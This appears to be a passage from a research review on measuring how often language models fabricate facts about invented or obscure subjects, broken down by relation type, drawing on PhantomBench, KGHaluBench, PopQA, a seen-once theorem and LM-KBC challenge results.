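One common training method only requires a true triple to outscore its corrupted versions by a set margin. Adding 100 to every score for "country" would not change the training error or any ranking. So if a model trained this way gives a building's country a score of 7 and a company's chief executive a score of 5, we cannot tell from those scores which answer is more likely to be correct.

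Another method converts the scores for a question into shares that add up to 1 across all the entities on the list. These shares look like probabilities, but none is set aside for "no answer". For a question about a living person's city of death, the shares of the listed entities still add up to 1, even though none of those entities is correct.

A third method gives each triple its own value between 0 and 1. All the values for a question can then be low, and a program could abstain whenever none passes a threshold. But training counts corrupted triples as false, even those that are true but missing from the graph. The values may therefore be too low for relations with many missing triples, which are often the relations with many answers.

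Rank-based tests cannot reveal these problems because they use only the order of the scores. Ali and colleagues recommend also examining the scores themselves.

### Predictions for language models

Low accuracy in completion differs from fabrication because a completion program ranks a fixed list of entities and puts one first even when it has no information. Its errors therefore do not show whether it would decline to answer if it could. Its test questions also nearly always have an answer. The results still suggest several predictions, though each could fail for language models.

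- Language models will be less accurate on questions with many right answers, such as who was born in Warsaw. This may fail because a completion test looks for one hidden answer, while a language model asked for one name can succeed with any of thousands. A request for a complete list would be a closer comparison.

- Language models will fabricate more often on relations whose answers are easy to guess without knowing the subject, such as a building's country. ConvE's correct answers for subjects with random vectors make this plausible. But ConvE had no way to decline, and a language model could learn to decline whenever a name is unfamiliar, whatever the relation.

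- False reversals will be most common when subject and object are of the same type, as with "parent of". DistMult makes this mistake because its formula ignores order. A language model processes words in order, so it may have the opposite problem and miss valid reversals.

- Symmetric relations will be easier than antisymmetric ones. In a graph, the reverse triple often supplies the answer. Text may mention a marriage only in an article about the more famous spouse, which gives a language model less help with a question about the other one.

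- Language models will extend tendencies too far, for example by inferring nationality from birthplace. In TransE one example is enough, because a single vector represents the relation for every subject. Language models have no such built-in vector for each relation, and their training text also describes exceptions, so they may need many more examples before they overextend a pattern.

- Null-valued relations will produce many fabrications, because completion programs name a city of death for the living as readily as for the dead. This is the weakest prediction of the six. The programs behave this way because their list has no entry for "no answer", whereas a language model can write that the person is still alive.

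## Measuring how often a model fabricates on each relation

Testing these predictions on language models requires measuring a fabrication rate for each relation, usually by asking about invented subjects. The counting is simple, but choices of method can affect the measured rate more than the relation does.

### The procedure

The measurement starts with a list of relations that vary in the property under study. A test of answer concentration, for example, needs both relations with a few common answers, such as a landmark's country, and relations whose answers rarely repeat, such as a person's father. Lu and colleagues used 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each, and left out two others because plausible subjects were hard to invent. Relations that call for a complete list of answers need separate scoring, because one reply can mix correct and made-up names.

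Lu and colleagues created the subjects by having ChatGPT generate pools of name parts, removing those with obvious links to real things, and combining the rest in a fixed pattern, such as first name plus last name for a person. They then looked up every name in Wikipedia and Wikidata. This check flagged only 5 of the 3,000 questions, all about superheroes such as Captain Lake. However, a name that passes the check may still belong to a real person. One question was about the father of Emily Brown, a name surely shared by many real women. Declining to answer is still right, but in this case because the question doesn't identify a particular Emily Brown.

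Each subject then goes into the same question template, so that wording does not vary within a relation. The accompanying instructions can matter even more. Qwen2.5-7B fabricated on 87.1% of questions under Lu and colleagues' short-phrase instruction and on 27.2% without it. When they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know, the rate fell to zero. Rates of zero can't show differences between relations, so a prompt that produces mid-range rates is more useful for comparing them, even if it isn't the safest for a working chatbot.

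A second language model usually classifies the replies as answers or abstentions, and people check a sample of its labels. Lu and colleagues counted hedged guesses as fabrications, whereas Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, told their judge to count a reply as an abstention if it expressed enough uncertainty. The same replies could therefore produce a lower fabrication rate under the *PHANTOMBENCH* definition.

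The last step is to report each rate with a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 200 questions and a fabrication rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 points either way. The rates for two relations measured this way have to differ by about 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

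The formula fails when the fabrication rate is very low or very high. If a model declines all 200 questions, the margin is zero, as if no further question could produce a fabrication. The Wilson interval, which works better at extreme rates, gives an upper limit of 1.9%. Both calculations account only for the random selection of subjects. A different template or pool of names could also change the rate.

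### Invented subjects or rare real ones

A model has no facts to recall about an invented subject, but the subject's name may look odd, and people mostly ask chatbots about things that exist. Rare real subjects are closer to ordinary use, but outsiders usually cannot check whether the training text mentioned a particular one. If a researcher asked a model which country each of 200 obscure villages is in, the replies would mix memory with guesswork, including guesses from the sound of a village's name.

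It therefore makes sense to measure fabrication rates mainly with invented subjects, and to use rare real ones to check that the relations rank in the same order.

Invented subjects also make relations harder to compare, because different relations often need different kinds of names. A question about which country something is in might use an invented landmark, while a question about a chief executive needs an invented company. If "Tedoso Hall" sounds more real than "Dalete Systems", a model might answer more questions about landmarks for that reason alone. Researchers can rate how real the names look and adjust for the ratings, or they can ask several different questions about the same name.

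### Why the test also needs known subjects

A model that declines every question has a fabrication rate of zero but is useless. The test therefore also needs questions about subjects the model knows, to measure how often it withholds an answer it could have given. For example, a test comparing two models could give each one 200 questions about invented subjects and 200 questions whose answers it has learned.

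| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented subjects: answered | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Known subjects: declined | 10 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Fabrication rate | 20% | 20% |
| Answers wrongly withheld | 5% | 45% |

The two models fabricate at the same rate, but Model A mostly separates what it has learned from what it has not, while Model B declines nearly half of the questions it could answer. Model A abstains on 80% of questions about invented subjects and 5% of questions about known ones, a gap of 75 points. Model B's gap is 35 points.

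Researchers can find known facts by telling the model to guess, asking each question in several wordings, and keeping the facts it gets right every time. On a relation with a dominant answer, this method also keeps some lucky guesses.

The comparison has to be made separately for each relation. A model that rarely fabricates the names of chief executives may be good at telling unfamiliar companies from familiar ones, or it may decline most questions about chief executives, even those of famous companies. Only the first would show that ignorance is easier to detect on that relation.

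### PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen's benchmark, PhantomBench, uses the invented-subject method with 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are entities such as events, creative works and places.

Their program makes a term by blending parts of real words and substituting the blend for a word in an existing term. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to give "entermolecule chemistry". It makes an entity by joining a common pattern to a distinctive name, as in "Battle for Wagner".

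Jung and Gonen then searched for each of the 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and dropped the 31,001 that appeared there. They also removed some of the entities that reused the same pattern.

An exact search can miss recent coinages and small variations in spelling, so they ran two more checks on 2,260 of the concepts. A model with web search judged that 4.6% existed, and the second check found close variants of 6.9% in Dolma. Leaving out either group changed the fabrication rates by about a third of a percentage point on average. The invented entities were less convincing in that their names sounded less specific. Human raters scored them 2.64 for specificity on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for rare real entities.

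Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on the full benchmark and the rest on smaller subsets. Averaged over the six, the fabrication rate was 16.2% for questions about whether a concept exists, 22.0% for its date, 28.7% for its place and 33.4% for its meaning. Without Gemma 3 12B, these averages fall to 10.2%, 11.1%, 17.7% and 22.8%, but the ranking stays the same. On a subset of terms, Jung and Gonen also asked about similar concepts, etymology and applications, and the models fabricated more often on these than on date or place.

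The low rate for existence questions shows that models often treat a concept as doubtful when asked whether it exists. "Where was it discovered?" presupposes that the concept exists, and models tend to answer as if it does. The table gives fabrication rates in percent for some of the models on the subsets of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities.

| Model | Concepts | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
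|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | terms | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| | entities | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | terms | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| | entities | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | terms | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| | entities | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | terms | 3.3 | 33.2 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| | entities | 10.4 | 31.7 | 37.8 | 40.3 |
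| Gemini 3.5 Flash | terms | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| | entities | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | terms | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| | entities | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

Newer models did not always fabricate less. On entities, Gemini 3.5 Flash fabricated much less than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3.6 Flash fell between the two. On the meaning of terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest fabrication rate of the three.

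Larger models were not reliably better either. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate for an entity's place fell from 33.3% to 16.1% as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose to 43.1% at 32 billion. On the same questions, Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 36.2%, compared with 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B model is also a later version, so size may not be the only cause.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found a related limit in a test on programming requests. The fabrication rate on requests that are impossible in theory fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. On requests involving plausible but nonexistent names, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A larger model may be able to work out that something is impossible, but it can't determine whether something exists by reasoning about its name.

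Two models that reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, GPT-OSS 20B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, had high rates on every attribute except existence. Jung and Gonen did not test a matching version of either model without reasoning, so their results cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

They also report that GPT-OSS fabricated less at medium reasoning than at low. Its rate for the place of terms dropped from 72.7% to 43.9%. But at medium, the model often ran out of space before answering. It finished only 24.5% of those questions, and the rate covers only the finished ones. If those were the easier ones to decline, the rate would have dropped even if reasoning didn't help.

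Specialized training had mixed effects. When asked about invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B fabricated answers to 47.2% of questions, compared with 90.1% for the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral 7B, fabricated answers to 76.0%, compared with 66.8% for the original.

Responses labeled as abstentions can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions and found false or invented details about related subjects in 17.2% of them. When they asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B said the incident was not widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport in 2017.

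### Do loosely constrained questions invite fabrication?

Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more about meaning, etymology and applications because these questions allow a wide range of plausible answers, whereas a date or place has to take a particular form. If so, the number of plausible answers would help predict how often a model fabricates on a relation.

The results for terms mostly fit the looseness explanation. Meaning had a higher rate than place in 11 of 13 model settings, counting GPT-OSS once for each reasoning level. But for entities, place had the higher rate in 7 of the 13. Place is at least as constrained for a festival as for a medical term, so looseness alone cannot explain the reversal.

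A simpler explanation is that a model can get the answer from the name. Many invented entities have a location in their names, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "London Runway International Auto Fashion Show". A term like "levamisole dermatitis" rarely contains such a clue. The same may apply to the meaning of terms, since a reader who knows the parts of a medical term can often guess its meaning.

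Questions about a term's date or place may also get low fabrication rates because the questions are odd, rather than because the model identifies the term as fake. For example, a reply that the concept did not emerge at any particular time counts as an abstention, even if it treats the concept as real.

A cleaner test would ask for the country, city and street of the same invented events, with no place names in their titles. These questions differ in how many answers are possible but concern the same subject and the same kind of fact. The fabrication rate should rise from country to street if having more possible answers increases fabrication, but fall if ease of guessing has a larger effect, as the completion results suggested.

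### Do invented concepts stand in for rare ones?

To see whether their results carry over to real concepts, Jung and Gonen also tested eight models on rare concepts, which occur at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which occur at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, attribute and type of concept, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for rare concepts and at 0.306 with those for common ones.

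The models also declined to answer about invented concepts in much the same ways as about rare ones. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five styles, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typing error. For the median model, 9% of the abstentions on invented concepts would have to change style to match the mix on rare concepts, compared with 43% to match the mix on common ones.

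The correlation supports using invented concepts as a substitute for rare ones, within limits. The two rates rise and fall together, but one could still be consistently higher than the other. The 64 combinations come from only eight models, and a model that readily declines to answer will do so on both kinds of concept. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether a given model would rank relations in the same order on invented and rare subjects.

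The same tests show why known subjects are needed. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had some of the lowest fabrication rates, but they also tended to decline more questions about common concepts. Some of those refusals were reasonable, because an abstract concept may have no date or place. Telling these apart from wrongly withheld answers would require a set of known facts rather than common names.

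### KGHaluBench

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, tested 25 models on real entities drawn at random from Wikidata. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words covering three facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. The instructions allow the model to say that it cannot answer if it does not know the entity well enough. The scoring program first compares the reply with the entity's Wikipedia description and checks the three facts only if the two match.

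Abstention rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-4.1 to 55.9% for GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-5 abstained on 10.1% of questions, GPT-5 mini on 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 49.4%. The rate for GPT-OSS 20B is surprising because the model fabricated so often on PhantomBench. The instruction that it could decline probably explains part of the difference, although the questions also differed.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B show how much abstention matters when models have similar knowledge. Both matched the Wikipedia description on 38.8% of questions. Llama declined 31.2% and described the wrong thing on the remaining 30.0%. Gemma declined only 2.5%, so it described the wrong thing on 58.7%.

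Models that abstained more did not always make fewer errors on the questions they attempted. Claude Sonnet 4 declined half the questions and GPT-4.1 almost none, but Sonnet still failed the description check on 13.0% of the questions it attempted, compared with 10.8% for GPT-4.1. Sonnet's training may have covered fewer of the entities, but it probably also declined to describe many that it could have described.

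Robertson and colleagues calculated an average score for each relation to estimate how difficult a question was, but did not publish results by relation. Their method would make such results difficult to interpret as fabrication rates. It scores abstention for the whole reply, so a model that describes a person but explicitly abstains from naming their children gets no credit for abstaining. The fact check also counts a missing fact as an error, just as it does a fabricated one.

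### How well known the subject is

Fabrication rates could differ between relations because of the subjects asked about rather than the structure of the relations. If the test questions about directors concern obscure films while those about countries concern famous landmarks, the director relation will seem more prone to fabrication than it is.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On almost every relation, models answered more accurately about popular subjects. The correlation was strongest for the largest GPT-3 model, at roughly 0.4. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, that model answered 19% correctly, slightly more than the 16% of a much smaller model.

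"Country" was the exception, as the models were accurate on it overall but their accuracy did not rise with the subject's popularity. Facts about obscure subjects should be harder to recall than facts about famous ones, so this suggests that many answers did not come from memory. Mallen and colleagues point to clues in the subject's name and to dominant answers, such as "red" for questions about color.

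The GPT-3 models are long out of date, and PopQA measured accuracy but not fabrication rates. The check is still useful. If accuracy on a relation is high regardless of how well known the subject is, the relation's answers are easy to guess, and the completion results predict the most fabrication on such relations.

More recent work confirms that popularity explains some of the variation in how well models do, but much remains unexplained. Robertson and colleagues built a difficulty score from seven measures of popularity, such as page views and links from other entities, and their estimates of how hard each type of entity and relation was. The score correlated at −0.40 with how well models did on a question. On PhantomBench, whose concepts have no popularity, models were still slightly more likely to fabricate about names that looked more plausible, with correlations of about 0.2.

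Popularity cannot directly explain a gap between two relations when every subject is invented, but it can still have an indirect effect. Articles about landmarks nearly always name the country, while articles about people often leave out the father. A model may therefore have been trained on far more sentences that give a landmark's country than sentences that name a person's father. Lu and colleagues list the frequency of each relation in the training text as a factor they could not measure.

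### Facts seen only once in training

Another rival explanation is the share of facts that appear exactly once in a model's training data. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, a language model's error rate on arbitrary facts (those that follow no pattern, such as birthdays) cannot fall much below that share. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to training data that includes "I don't know" replies.

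The proof builds on a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, about 20% of the next birds will probably belong to species not yet on the list. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) similarly describes hallucination as a product of the many rare facts that a training sample only partly covers. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, roughly 20% of the birthdays a model produces will be for people whose birthdays it never saw, so it can only guess them.

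Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the seen-once share, w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and those answers' share of the training data.

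For birthdays in a fixed format, w is 364. Suppose s is 0.20 and δ is 0.01.

- With 100 million training examples, the third term is about 0.015. The error rate is then at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.17, or 17%.
- With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118, and the minimum drops to about 7%.
- With 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90. The result is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing.

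Relation structure affects the guarantee through w, the number of wrong answers. A question about a continent has six wrong answers, so the theorem subtracts 2/w, or 0.33, which exceeds a seen-once share of 0.20. The seen-once share therefore sets no minimum on how often models fabricate continents, though the actual rate could be high or low. A more general version of the theorem subtracts the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones, so the guarantee also weakens when a question has many right answers. Continents and countries also violate the assumption that facts follow no pattern, because names and common answers give clues.

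The theorem applies to base models, before the training that turns them into assistants. That training can teach a model to decline to answer, which makes δ large and removes the guarantee. The theorem also averages over questions like those in the training data, so it gives no fabrication rate for invented subjects.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled how often each fact appeared in training to test the effect on fabrication. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on film facts. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%.

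They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. The models again made fewer false statements when the training data had fewer seen-once facts, but the seen-once share did not fully determine the rate. In one model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%, while the seen-once share stayed at 27.65%. The repetition made the model less calibrated, and the theorem allows a less calibrated model to have a lower error rate.

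Miao and Kearns's biographies drew on 100,000 names but only 174 college majors, so the study could have compared attributes that have many possible values with those that have few. It combined the attributes into overall rates instead, so it supports the seen-once explanation but doesn't test it against relation structure.

### Separating the explanations with a regression

A regression estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. For model m and relation r, a simple version is:

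fabrication rate = aₘ + b × structure + c × obscurity + d × seen-once share + error

Structure could be measured by answer concentration or by the average number of objects per subject. Obscurity measures how obscure the relation's typical real subjects are. Each model has its own intercept aₘ, so a model that fabricates more on every relation does not distort the comparison. If b stays clearly above zero with the other factors included, structure helps predict fabrication beyond what those factors explain.

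The method works only if the factors vary separately. Suppose one model produces these rates on four relations:

| Relation | Answers | Seen-once share | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | concentrated | low | 60% |
| B | concentrated | high | 70% |
| C | spread out | low | 20% |
| D | spread out | high | 30% |

Comparing A with C, or B with D, shows that concentrated answers add 40 points. Comparing A with B, or C with D, shows that a high seen-once share adds 10. If the researcher had tested only B and C, they could not have calculated how much of the 50-point gap came from each factor.

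The seen-once share is the hardest column to fill in because most companies keep their training data private. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with public training data. For example, OLMo 7B, which Jung and Gonen tested, was trained on Dolma, so researchers could count how often each fact appears there.

Popularity is easier to study because it varies among the subjects of a single relation, so a regression on individual questions about real subjects can estimate its effect from thousands of data points. The regression should allow that effect to differ between relations, since PopQA showed a clear trend for film directors and none for countries.

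A structural measure such as answer concentration has one value per relation, however many questions a researcher asks. Lu and colleagues had 60 data points from four models and 15 relations, but only 15 observations of structure. They clustered their standard errors by relation so that the four results for each relation would not count as four independent findings. They also added their controls for the appearance of names one at a time, because 15 relations are too few to estimate many effects at once.

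With 15 relations, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from 0.13 to 0.85. With 100 relations, that range would narrow to between 0.46 and 0.71. Asking 2,000 questions per relation instead of 200 would make each relation's rate more precise but would hardly narrow the range for the correlation. PhantomBench has more than 62,000 concepts, but its questions cover only seven attributes, so it provides a sample of only seven for comparing types of question.

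## Checking relations with no answer, one answer or many answers

Researchers compared language models' accuracy by cardinality years before they measured fabrication. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced LAMA, a test in which a model fills in the missing word of a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". On the largest part of LAMA, which covered 41 Wikidata relations, BERT-large, a leading model at the time, ranked the right word first for 74.5% of questions about one-to-one relations, 34.2% of those about many-to-one relations and 24.3% of those about many-to-many relations.

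Only two of the 41 relations were one-to-one, so the first figure is weak evidence about cardinality. A program that always gave each relation's most common object would have scored about 24% on many-to-one relations and 22% on many-to-many relations, so BERT's lead over it was small on most of the test.

LAMA cannot measure fabrication on questions that have no answer, because each of its questions has exactly one stored answer. It includes questions about where people died, but only for people whose place of death is on record. A model that names a city of death for every living person could score the same on LAMA as one that answers that they are still alive.

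### The LM-KBC 2025 challenge

LM-KBC, a yearly competition in building knowledge graphs from language models, includes questions with no answer, one answer or many. LM-KBC's *Knowledge Base Construction from Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) required every team to use the same model, Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning it or looking anything up. The winner scored 0.44. The top score on the LM-KBC (2024) leaderboard was 0.92, but teams could consult outside sources that year, and the set of relations was slightly different.

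The test had 477 questions about six relations. In *LM-KBC 2025*, Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues (2025) report drawing about half of each relation's subjects from well-known entities and half from obscure ones, which makes differences in fame a less likely explanation for gaps between relations.

For each question, the organizers calculated precision (the share of the given answers that were right), recall (the share of the stored answers that the system gave) and a combined score:

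F1 = 2 × right answers given ÷ (answers given + answers stored)

They then averaged each measure over the questions. A number counted as right if it was within 5% of the stored value.

Five teams took part, each with a different approach:

- Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq, in *ReWiSe*, collected 20 replies to each question and combined them by voting.
- He and Razniewski (2025), in *Combining Self-Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Divide-and-Conquer*, had the model describe the subject first and then extract the answer from its own description. They split questions about awards into smaller ones.
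- Creo and colleagues inserted trained-style vectors, known as soft prompts, into the model's reasoning in place of ordinary words.
- Sam (2025), in *Examining 4-bit quantized Qwen3-8B for object prediction @ LM-KBC 2025*, wrote a separate prompt by hand for each relation.
- Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2025) used the model both to generate answers and to judge them.

The table shows F1 for each approach and for the organizers' baseline, which gave the model five examples and took its first reply.

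| Relation | Possible answers | ReWiSe | Description first | Soft prompts | Hand-written prompts | Model as judge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land borders | none to many | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| City of death | none or one | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Stock exchange | none to several | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Area | one number | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
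| Award winners | up to hundreds | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Stadium capacity | one number | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| All questions | | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The number of right answers does not predict these scores well. Land borders had the best F1, at 0.89, even though many countries have several neighbors. The best F1 for stadium capacity was 0.15, even though a stadium has only one capacity. The completion results suggested that questions with many answers would be harder, which fits award winners but not land borders or stadium capacity.

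A country's neighbors come from a short list of famous entities, and an atlas or encyclopedia usually lists them together, whereas a stadium's capacity is an arbitrary number that can change with every renovation. How often and how consistently the training text states a fact probably matters more here than how many answers there are.

### What the city-of-death scores imply

On city of death, the baseline had a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.65, while ReWiSe had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64. The scoring treats blank answers in an unusual way, so it would be wrong to read these scores as showing that ReWiSe recalled the same cities as the baseline but stopped inventing others.

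A blank reply always gets full precision because it contains no wrong answers. In a set of baseline results from LM-KBC (2024), for example, one model gave blank replies to all 100 questions about how many episodes a series has, and got a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0. Similarly, in the 2025 results, the entry that used the model as a judge had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0 on stadium capacity, which is possible only if the precision came from blank replies.

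When the stored answer is blank, any reply gets full recall, because there was nothing to recall. The baseline's scores imply this rule. Naming the correct city adds equally to precision, recall and F1, so with an F1 of 0.08, correct cities can account for only 0.08 of the baseline's 0.65 recall. The other 0.57 must come from questions with no stored answer.

The possible outcomes for a single question are therefore:

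| Stored answer | Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | blank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| none | a city | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a city | blank | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a city | the right city | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a city | a wrong city | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one row has recall without F1, and only one has precision without F1. The number of each error follows by subtraction:

share of questions where a system named a city although none was stored = recall − F1

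share of questions where a system left a stored city blank = precision − F1

There were 100 questions about city of death, so 0.01 corresponds to one question. For ReWiSe, the first share is 0.64 − 0.56 = 0.08, or 8 people, and the second is 0.85 − 0.56 = 0.29, or 29 people. ReWiSe gave the right reply for 56 people and a wrong city for the remaining 7.

| Approach | Right reply | City named, none stored | Stored city left blank | Wrong city |
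|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiSe | 56 | 8 | 29 | 7 |
| Description first | 41 | 24 | 24 | 11 |
| Soft prompts | 54 | 6 | 39 | 1 |
| Hand-written prompts | 9 | 57 | 0 | 34 |
| Model as judge | 52 | 6 | 39 | 3 |
| Baseline | 8 | 57 | 0 | 35 |

The scores also imply that 57 or 58 people had no stored city. The baseline gave an answer for 57 such people, so there were at least that many. Each of them adds 0.01 to recall, and the lowest recall was 0.58, so there were at most 58. ReWiSe therefore fabricated answers to about 14% of the questions about these people.

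ReWiSe's recall of 0.64 therefore includes 57 or 58 people for whom any reply would have earned credit. It named the right city for only 6 or 7 of the 42 or 43 people who had one, which is no better than the baseline's 7 or 8. It scored higher than the baseline because it left questions blank. A program that left all 100 questions blank would have had an F1 of 0.57 or 0.58, higher than all five teams.

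Some of the baseline's 57 apparent fabrications may be the word "None" rather than invented cities. The model was supposed to write "None" if there was no answer, and the scoring may have counted that word as a city. Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq's results on a separate validation set make this likely. Without step-by-step reasoning, precision was 0.07 for a single reply and 0.88 for a vote over 20 replies.

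Voting could have this effect if the invented cities all differed, since "None" could then win with only a few votes. But the subtractions show that the vote left 38 stored cities blank, while the single replies left none blank. "None" needs at least two of the 20 votes, or a tenth, to win without a tie, so single replies to those 38 questions should have produced about four blanks or more. They produced no blanks, which suggests that the software turned "None" into a blank only after the vote.

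The baseline therefore invented at most 57 cities. The count for Sam's entry may also be an upper limit, since that entry did not process the model's replies. The other four approaches named a city for 6 to 24 of the people who had none stored, giving fabrication rates of about 10% to 42%. All four used the same model on the same relation, so the method of questioning alone can change the rate fourfold.

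Some of those cities could be correct. Under the definition that AKBC (2026) published for the next edition, the stored answer is blank for living people and for dead people whose city of death is unknown.

### How ReWiSe combines answers

ReWiSe starts with 20 examples of reasoning that Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq wrote by hand. For land borders, the reasoning goes around the country by compass direction. For city of death, it starts with whether the person has died, and for awards, it covers a subgroup, such as the winners from one year. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated 4,590 more examples by imitating these, and the researchers kept the 2,878 that led to correct or partly correct answers.

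For each test question, ReWiSe shows Qwen3-8B five of these examples at random and collects a reply, then repeats this 20 times with new examples. It discards the reasoning and combines the answers by a rule that depends on the relation:

- For city of death, the most frequent answer wins, and "None" counts as a candidate.
- For area and capacity, it takes the median of the 20 numbers, so a few wild guesses have little effect.
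- For relations with several answers, it keeps every name that appears in a large enough share of the replies. The threshold is 50% for land borders, 30% for stock exchanges and 5% for award winners.

Suppose four replies about the neighbors of the United States are "Canada, Mexico", "Mexico", "Canada" and "Canada, Panama". No complete list appears twice, so a vote on whole lists would be tied. A 50% threshold instead keeps each country that appears in at least half the replies. Canada appears in three and Mexico in two, so both stay, while Panama appears in only one and is dropped.

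Across the validation set, voting raised F1 from 0.197 to 0.415 with reasoning and from 0.180 to 0.390 without it. It added 25 to 43 points on the three relations that can have no answer, but only 3 to 7 on area and capacity, which always have one. If single replies of "None" counted as wrong answers, much of the larger gain came from correct formatting, and voting prevents less fabrication than the overall F1 gain suggests.

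### Results from 2026

In 2026 the competition moved to AKBC, a workshop at the EMNLP conference in Budapest, where teams presented their work in October. The competition kept the six relations and the ban on fine-tuning and outside sources, but teams could now use any open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters in total.

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, scored 0.684 with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, scored 0.62 with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The organizers' baseline scored 0.30. The table compares their F1 scores with the best 2025 result on each relation.

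| Relation | Best 2025 entry | Khalil and Mourad's system | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land borders | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Stock exchange | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Area | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| City of death | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Award winners | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Stadium capacity | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The 2026 models were about three times as large, so better prompting explains only part of the improvement. Scores for area and capacity now differ by about 50 points in both systems, although both relations have one numerical answer for each subject. Bui and colleagues report that their system often confused a venue with a larger one of the same name in the same city.

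Results for city of death hardly improved. Khalil and Mourad's system had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.63. By the same subtractions, it named a city for about 6 people who had none stored and gave no city for about 33 people who had one, so its main weakness was withholding answers or not having them.

Khalil and Mourad report that, across all relations, the system left 89% of the no-answer questions blank, so it fabricated answers to about 11% of them. Of all the questions it left blank, 28% did have an answer.

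Part of that result came from asking whether the person was alive before asking where they had died. Khalil and Mourad's system completed the sentence "As of 1 July 2026, X is …" 16 times and left the city blank if all 16 completions were "alive". This raised the F1 for city of death by 0.03. Voting removes invented cities that vary between replies, but it keeps a city that the model names consistently, such as the one where a living person lives. Asking separately whether the person has died can catch that error.

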